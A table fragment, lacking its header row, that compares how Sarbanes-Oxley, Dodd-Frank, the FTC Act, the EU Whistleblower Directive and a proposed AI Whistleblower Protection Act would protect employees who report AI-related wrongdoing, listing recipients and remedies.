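| Sarbanes-Oxley | Possibly, as fraud at a listed company | Possibly, if it misleads investors | Managers, federal agencies, Congress | Reinstatement, back pay, other losses |
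| Dodd-Frank | Possibly, if it misleads investors | Possibly, if it misleads investors | SEC | Reinstatement, double back pay |
| FTC Act | No employee protection | No employee protection | Not applicable | None for employees |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Possibly, under the AI Act or consumer law | Yes, under the AI Act | Employer, authorities, sometimes the public | Set by each country, with the burden of proof on the employer |
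| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not enacted) | Probably, if it breaks federal law | Probably, as an ignored danger | Managers, regulators, law enforcement, Congress | Reinstatement, double back pay |
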